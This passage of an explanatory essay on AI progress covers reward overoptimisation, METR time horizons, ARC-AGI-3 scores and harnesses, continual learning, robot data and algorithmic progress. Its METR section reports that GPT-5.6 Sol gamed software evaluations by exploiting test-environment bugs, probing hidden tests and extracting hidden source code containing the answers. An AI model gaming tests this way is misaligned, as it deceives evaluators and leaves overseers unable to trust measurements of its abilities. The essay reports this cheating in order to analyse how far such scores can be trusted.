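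The experiment used an artificial judge, and real human preferences may be less tidy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fitted methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pointed out that Gao's team had varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. Developers need such a law to know how far they can safely optimise a proxy.

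### Three scores for one model

Even a system's abilities can be hard to measure when its score doesn't reflect how well it does the intended task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

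In some attempts GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. For example, it submitted programs designed to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

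| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR usually counts these attempts as failures, but that could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the same tasks without cheating.

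The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours shows that a system can be much better at getting a high score than at doing the work the score is meant to represent. It does not measure how much hidden ability the model had. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, and its results do not establish which part of GPT-5.6 Sol's training led to the cheating. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its strongest competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

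### Better than people, but not optimal

Chess programs have been better than the best human players for decades. *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that the top programs still get stronger with each season of computer competitions, so it is unclear whether they are close to perfect play. Zhou and Riis quote 2021 ratings of 3,555 for Stockfish 14 and 3,375 for Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played against. With that 180-point difference, Stockfish 14 would score about 74 per cent against Stockfish 8. Stockfish 8 was therefore well short of optimal, although no human could compete with it in normal play.

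Most arguments about AI risk require only that a system outperform people. A system that can plan, persuade or break into computers better than any person could be dangerous even if a perfect system would easily beat it, so evidence that training stops short of the optimum does little to weaken these arguments. That evidence matters much more for arguments based on theorems about optimal policies, because KataGo does not play optimally even in Go, the one game it was trained on.

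Weaknesses like KataGo's might also help people stop a system that is better than they are. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, even though people had used KataGo since 2019. Finding the ring attack required an unchanging copy of the program, many practice games and a lot of compute. Developers can study their own systems this way before releasing them, but someone who has to respond quickly to an unfamiliar system usually cannot.

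## How quickly does a trained system adapt to something new?

KataGo lost repeatedly to the same ring attack because its weights stayed fixed while it played. A language model's weights also stay fixed while people use it, yet it can learn a new notation or the rules of an unfamiliar game within minutes. How much new information the model can take in, and how long it retains it, depend on where that information is stored.

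### Four places to put a new manual

Suppose a company has written its own programming library and wants a language model to use it. Nothing in the model's training text mentions the library.

A trained system adapts most quickly through in-context learning, in which someone puts new material, such as a manual, into the prompt. The network's attention layers compare each token with the earlier ones and pass on information from those that are relevant. The simplest known mechanism, an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If the manual contains "load_table(file, key)", the model will tend to complete the next "load_table(" with "file, key)". One example can be enough, but the effect ends with the conversation.

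Notes and retrieval keep the information in files outside the network. A search program can add the relevant pages of the manual to each prompt, or the model can write notes and read them later. People can check and correct these files. However, the search may return the wrong page, and the notes may omit a detail that is needed later.

Fine-tuning stores new information in the model's weights. It works well for skills close to what the model can already do. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable chatbot by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. New facts are harder to teach this way. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learned examples containing unfamiliar facts more slowly than other examples, and that as it learned the unfamiliar ones, it made up more answers to other questions.

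Full retraining adds the manual to the pretraining data and starts again from random weights. The model learns the library alongside everything else, so the new material does not overwrite the old. However, the run takes weeks or months.

| Route | What changes | New data needed | How long it lasts | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The computation on the current input | One example to a whole book | One conversation | The prompt fills up |
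| Notes and retrieval | Files outside the network | One document or note | Until someone deletes the file | Bad searches, missing details |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Often hundreds to thousands of examples | Until further training disturbs it | Damage to old skills, poor grasp of new facts |
| Full retraining | All the weights | The old collection plus the new text | As long as the model is in use | Cost, delay, rarely stated facts |

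Fine-tuning sometimes works with much less data. Each puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. The best entries in a 2024 competition briefly trained a network on each puzzle's examples before answering it, usually adding flipped or recoloured copies. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, this technique scored 53.5 per cent on the hidden puzzles.

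### What a prompt can teach

In 2024 Google tested in-context learning with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. It gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar of about 500 pages, a dictionary and some 400 translated sentences, all in the prompt. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that in experiments of this kind almost all the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. The model may therefore have relied on the grammar rules much less than the person did.

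Information in the prompt is also often easier for a model to use than the same information in its weights. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", which is easy for a model with the statement in its prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported a similar advantage for in-context learning on several other kinds of inference. They addressed this by putting new text in a model's prompt, having the model write out the text's implications, and adding those implications to the fine-tuning data.

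These tests give the model the information it needs. People in a new job or an unfamiliar building also have to work out what they are supposed to achieve and decide what to try.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests this more active kind of learning with small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use at most five keys, an undo key and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity that the designers expect everyone to have. Later levels combine mechanisms that the player discovered in earlier ones.

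The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presented this as the first chance for a formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) gives this as the official scoring rule. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 per cent, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, so every completed level scores at least 4 per cent.

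An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 31.7 per cent

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which would be 10/15 here. The final result is the average over all games.

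To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people completed each one, though many did not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

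### From half a per cent to 62.7

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the 55 hidden games used for testing commercial models. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and that there was time to test only one of its reasoning settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

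Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games in a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between moves | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning as well |
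| Long games | The model must preserve what matters in its notes | The provider's software compresses the earlier conversation |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Astra's score at maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Astra's score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had examined the effect of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A single picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures, and one action can produce several.

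OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older parts of a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier games, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra on the hidden games support the same conclusion.

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference comes from what the model could keep from one move to the next. Training had given it general skills in exploring and planning, but what it learned about a particular game existed only in its notes and preserved reasoning. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction the player faced. If someone deleted the notes and reasoning and restarted the game, Astra would have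 to discover the rules again. The result is therefore evidence of very good in-context learning, but it provides little evidence about lasting learning.

### Which score to use

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives each one the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra's score is 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times Sol's.

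The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their thoughts between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says that critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism does not match ARC Prize's account, in which the adapter provides memory, not advice about the games.

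A Duke University harness with built-in strategies raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize concludes from such successes that the models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, by contrast, argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. The company ran the test itself, so the figure does not replace the verified 30.16 per cent.

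With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

Thinking does not lower the score under this rule, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, but it does cost money. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

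Some of Astra's apparent speed may also come from practice before the test. The foundation believes developers' models had seen a lot of material resembling its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, used the usual numbering of the puzzle colours in its reasoning even though the prompt did not mention it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on many similar games. That would make the score a poorer guide to how the model handles something unfamiliar.

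The games are also simpler than most real work because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, every level has a definite end, and nothing happens while the player thinks. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that it shows human-level general intelligence.

### Facts that training rarely repeats

A model has to change its weights to learn something permanently, and learning this way is much less efficient than learning from a prompt. Researchers can study this with facts by counting how often the training text states them. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. It answered about 25 per cent correctly when around ten training documents contained the relevant facts, and over 55 per cent when around 10,000 did.

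In 2025 researchers compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on facts that the text stated often, but they differed notably on rare ones. A test of common facts can therefore make two models look equally efficient when one needs far more repetition than the other.

If the company with the new library adds one manual to trillions of tokens of pretraining text, the model may learn little from it. The company may get better results by putting the right page in the prompt. It could also have a model write varied explanations and exercises based on the manual, so that the material appears more often in training.

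### Learning one thing and losing another

Repeated training on new material can make a system lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits, then taught it to add two. The network learned the new sums easily, but after a single round of training on them it could no longer answer the old ones properly.

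An example with two weights shows why this happens. Let the output be

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at zero. Gradient descent changes them equally until both equal 1. Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now solves task B, but its output for task A has dropped from 2 to 1.

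The weights w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone did not find them because its loss did not depend on A. If the network had been trained on both examples in turn, it would have approached these weights.

Mixing old examples with new ones, known as replay, is the most dependable way to keep a system from forgetting earlier tasks. It requires keeping the old data and training on it again, which takes more compute. Full retraining is the most thorough form of replay. Other methods limit changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier tasks, which protects old skills but can make new ones harder to learn.

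### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues studied this problem, called loss of plasticity, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, such as two species of animal, using 600 training pictures of each kind. They tested the network only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score.

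The network classified up to 89 per cent of test pictures correctly on early tasks, but only 77 per cent by the 2,000th task, about as many as a simple linear model. The later tasks were no harder on average, so the earlier training had damaged the network's ability to learn.

Another experiment started with five classes of pictures and added five more at a time until there were 100. At first the network benefited from what it had already learned. By the end it was about five percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

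Part of the explanation is that some ReLU units come to output zero for every input. Their gradient is then zero too, so training can no longer change their incoming weights. Other weights grow large, so each training step changes them relatively little. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least useful units. With this change, the network kept learning well through 5,000 tasks.

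These networks were tiny compared with language models, and language models usually go through only a few training stages. Loss of plasticity may therefore matter little for today's models, but it would matter much more for a system that trained on each day's work for years.

### Recent attempts at continual learning

In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a method for continual learning, which aims to teach a language model new facts without erasing what it already knows. Their model had a large store of memory slots, only a few of which were active for any given token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. This reduced the model's score on an established question-answering test by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 71 per cent for a common method that trains a small set of extra weights.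 The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) had a model write its own study material about a passage and then fine-tune on that material. They used reinforcement learning to reward material that led to better answers. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it was trained on a series of passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

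Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on supplied solutions, even when both lead to the same score on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities from their starting point. In 2026 they built on this finding with a method in which a model with a worked example in its prompt teaches a copy of itself without the example. The copy makes attempts and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. This trains into the copy's weights an ability the model already had in context.

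In late 2025, Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz published a design called Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly, so recent information doesn't have to overwrite older knowledge immediately. The models they tested were small by current standards.

I find the work on moving in-context learning into the weights the most promising, because models already learn so well from a prompt. But learning on the job requires much more than avoiding most of the damage from one batch of facts. A new employee learns thousands of small things over a year, many of which correct earlier ones, and few experiments have tested anything comparable.

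### Robots

Unlike text, the data robots need has not built up over centuries. A video of a hand folding a shirt does not record the forces involved or the commands that would make a particular robot do the same. Developers therefore pay people to operate robots by remote control, and record what they do. Patel notes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid within hours, which suggests that the hardware is often good enough and the robot's learning falls short.

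Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 (2024) on about 10,000 hours of recorded robot work, equal to five years of full-time employment. Teaching it a further task took about five hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours. A child has been awake for about 55,000 hours by the age of 12, although much of what a child knows about handling objects comes from senses that many robots lack.

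Training on more varied data can reduce how much new data a robot needs in a new place. Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5 (2025), learned from about 400 hours of work by mobile robots in around 100 homes and other locations, together with data from other robots and the web. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it still made mistakes. It already knew these kinds of chores, and doing them in a new room is easier than learning a new chore.

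Practice makes robots more reliable. In late 2025 the company trained a later version on its own attempts and on corrections from human operators. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, the robot got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often. Patel thinks that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended work. The published results are consistent with that, since they show robots becoming good at particular tasks but not yet learning new ones as quickly as people do.

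### What one copy learns, every copy can have

A common reply is that an AI system has to learn a skill only once. Each of a surgeon's students needs years of training, but a developer can copy a trained model's weights exactly. A model with 5 trillion one-byte parameters takes up 5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over an hour. As Patel argues, very inefficient training can therefore still be worthwhile.

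Copies can also gather experience in parallel. If a skill takes 10,000 attempts of an hour each, one robot would need about 14 months without a break, while 1,000 robots could make the attempts in ten hours. The robots need no less data in total, but they collect it sooner. This works only if the attempts can take place at the same time, and it doesn't shorten any single attempt. A thousand copies cannot find out in a day how a crop grows over a season, or how a customer will react next month to a decision made today.

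Combining what different copies have learned is harder than copying one of them. If one copy has trained in a hospital and another in a law firm, averaging their weights may give a model that is worse at both jobs. Developers can instead train a single model on both sets of records, but they then have to deal with forgetting again, and the hospital may not be allowed to share its records. Notes are much easier to pass on. One copy of Astra could give its notes on a game to every other copy at once, although each would have to reread them every time it played.

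Copying a trained system copies its mistakes as well as its skills. A human amateur who learns the ring attack on one copy of KataGo can use it against every other copy of the same version, until the developers train a new version.

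## How fast do AI systems improve by the calendar?

Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI alone released six models that each set a record on an index of general capability kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. This pace is possible even if the systems learn inefficiently, as long as developers can give each generation more compute, better data and better training methods.

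### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs a model on each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve links the model's chance of success to the time people needed. One way to write it is

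p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and s is 0.9, the model should complete 78 per cent of one-hour tasks and 22 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be 51 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model can keep working. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows the code.

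In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and estimated again how quickly the horizon of the leading models doubles:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 a year, and a doubling every 89 days by about 17. The pace has clearly risen, but the exact figure depends on the tasks used. With the new set of tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

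Recent models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, which is one reason its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are in dispute.

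METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. A LessWrong post from earlier in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found the same pace. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute spending, but the November figure does not show one yet.

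The new set also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### The same trend in real work

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its own staff gave to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares March with October:

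| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Fitting METR's curve through the two success rates for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are rough because they extend a curve drawn through two points. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

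The calculation helps to explain a disagreement about the pace of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the famous charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. After adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, he puts the 80 per cent horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's trend are 41 and 33 times higher. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. Both sides can be right, because agents now sometimes finish long tasks that were beyond them in March but still often fail at short ones. People who can check the results and discard the failures benefit from the new ability to finish long tasks, but people who need to rely on every result have to wait until agents fail less often.

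### An index built from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests. It gives each model one number for ability and each test one number for difficulty, like the method from school testing that Truong and colleagues used. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Among models without reasoning, the highest score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the index became 90 per cent faster, and finds that growth in METR's time horizons became 40 per cent faster in October 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according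 to the same Russian report.

The newest record is higher than this trend predicts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. The gain since GPT-5 is 24 points in 15 months, or 19 a year. This is only one score, and Epoch's intervals for earlier record holders often extend about three points either way. Part of the increase may come from AI's growing role in AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to this growing role.

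The index and the time horizon agree well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. But both measures rely mainly on tasks with a definite right answer, so we can infer little from their agreement about the work that models did badly in METR's November tests.

### How much comes from compute

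Epoch estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. Chip supply is growing more slowly, as Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at that rate and the largest training run grows fivefold, the largest run's share of capacity doubles every year. Starting from 5 per cent of the world's capacity, the largest run would need all of it in a little over four years.

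Researchers usually credit the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. They measure it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this factor from language models' losses in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). A later project, summarised in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones.

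| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Over 200 results on two standard texts, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Record-setting models on many tests | about 6 times |
| Scher | Cheapest models to reach a level that others had already reached | 16 to 60 times |

Scher's figure is so high partly because reproducing an existing ability is easier than developing a new one. A developer who wants to match last year's best model knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on a large one's answers. The figure is a good guide to how quickly the resources needed for an existing ability fall, but not to how quickly the best models improve.

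Epoch's estimate is a residual, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the effect of compute. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Better algorithms raise a model's score without more compute. On the paper's scale, the best models gain about 0.6 units a year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.4 units, and compute grows fivefold in a year, then compute accounts for 0.28 units of the yearly gain and algorithms for the other 0.32. Compute would have to grow by a factor of 10^(0.32/0.4), or about 6, to add as much as the algorithms do.

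The answer is very sensitive to k. If a tenfold increase in compute added 0.3 units instead of 0.4, the same calculation would give a 20-fold annual saving, and if it added 0.5, the saving would be about 3-fold. Developers have usually raised compute and improved their methods at the same time, so k cannot be determined precisely from the data. The estimate of 6 therefore has a plausible range from low single figures to several tens.

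On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold yearly increase in compute and a sixfold yearly saving in compute from better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. If the saving is threefold, the increase in compute accounts for about 60 per cent of progress.

### Savings that appear only at large scale

A single yearly figure also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing important innovations one at a time from small models. Earlier work had put the total saving between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. The innovations removed explained a factor of less than 10, and others in the literature explained another factor of less than 10. Together that is less than a hundredfold saving over eleven years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

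Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers. A Transformer's loss falls more steeply than an LSTM's as compute grows. For example, suppose an old method's reducible loss is proportional to F^−0.05 and a new one's to F^−0.06, where F is compute in units of the smallest experiment. The old method needs F^1.2 units to match the new one, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of F^0.2. There is no saving at F = 1, but the factor is about 6 at F = 10,000 and 100 at F = 10 billion. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold saving at the largest scale by extrapolating from their own experiments and adding published estimates.

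In 2024, Ho and colleagues left changes in steepness out of their main model because their fits suggested that the effect was negligible. But their data came from many papers in which the size, the text and the method all changed together, which made it hard to distinguish a steeper line from a higher one. Gundlach's team compared the two kinds of network directly, which is a better test, though the total still depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

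*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Gundlach et al., 2026) argues that faster algorithms are not a substitute for more chips. It criticizes the usual formula, C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T), better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A further to a million adds nothing. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute would also make such improvements harder to discover, because small experiments do not reveal them.

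### Better learning or better data

These estimates all measure capability per unit of training compute, not sample efficiency, and a method can save compute by using more data. Chinchilla, for example, did better than Gopher with the same compute, which counts as algorithmic progress, but it trained on almost five times as much text.

The estimates based on test scores also count every gain that doesn't come from training compute as algorithmic progress, including gains from cleaner text, examples written by paid experts, and new practice problems for RL. They even count gains from longer reasoning during the test, which raises a model's score without making it a better learner.

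Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate these causes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, and may change only the training method. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that the training time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two. This 33-fold speedup over roughly two years, or nearly 6-fold a year, came from 82 improvements averaging about 4 per cent each. METR estimates that each 1 per cent gain takes a person around 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail. But some of the speedup comes from making the chips work faster, which does not help a model learn more from each example. Gundlach's results also give reason to doubt that every trick for a small model would work in a large one.

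Better data can have a similar effect. In 2024 Jeffrey Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM, a contest in which the training method is fixed and entrants may change only the text. Their own 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on a broad set of language tests, with 6.6 times less training compute. The comparison favors their model, because Meta had trained its small model far beyond the compute-optimal point. Still, it shows that choosing text well can save as much compute as a year or more of what these studies call algorithmic progress.

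The evidence is good that training methods have improved, but much weaker that leading models now learn much more from each token. These results fit Patel's suspicion that progress has come mainly from broader and better data, as long as that view allows for large gains in compute efficiency too.

### Why a training run takes months

Each new generation also needs time to train. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used up to 16,384 chips. At about 400 trillion useful operations per second each, that many chips would need 67 days.

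Developers could save money on chips by training for longer, but Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch explained in 2022 why very long runs make little sense. A run that starts later can use better methods and chips. Suppose these improve by a factor of e^g a year, and a run keeps whatever it had at the start. A run that starts at time S and has to end at time T then achieves

(T − S) × e^(gS)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. If only methods improve, by a factor of 3 a year, g is 1.1 and the best run length is about 11 months. If they improve by a factor of 6, it is under 7 months. If chips also improve, the best length is shorter still. The argument is weaker because developers can sometimes upgrade a run while it is in progress, but it explains why runs should be shorter when progress is faster.

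### The limit on splitting up the work

More chips shorten a training run only up to a point, because gradient descent must take its steps in sequence. With more chips, each step can process a larger batch of examples, which makes the gradient more accurate and reduces the number of steps needed. But once the random error in the gradient is small, a larger batch hardly improves the direction of a step, and the curvature of the loss still limits how long the step can be.

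Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off in 2018 with the formula

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

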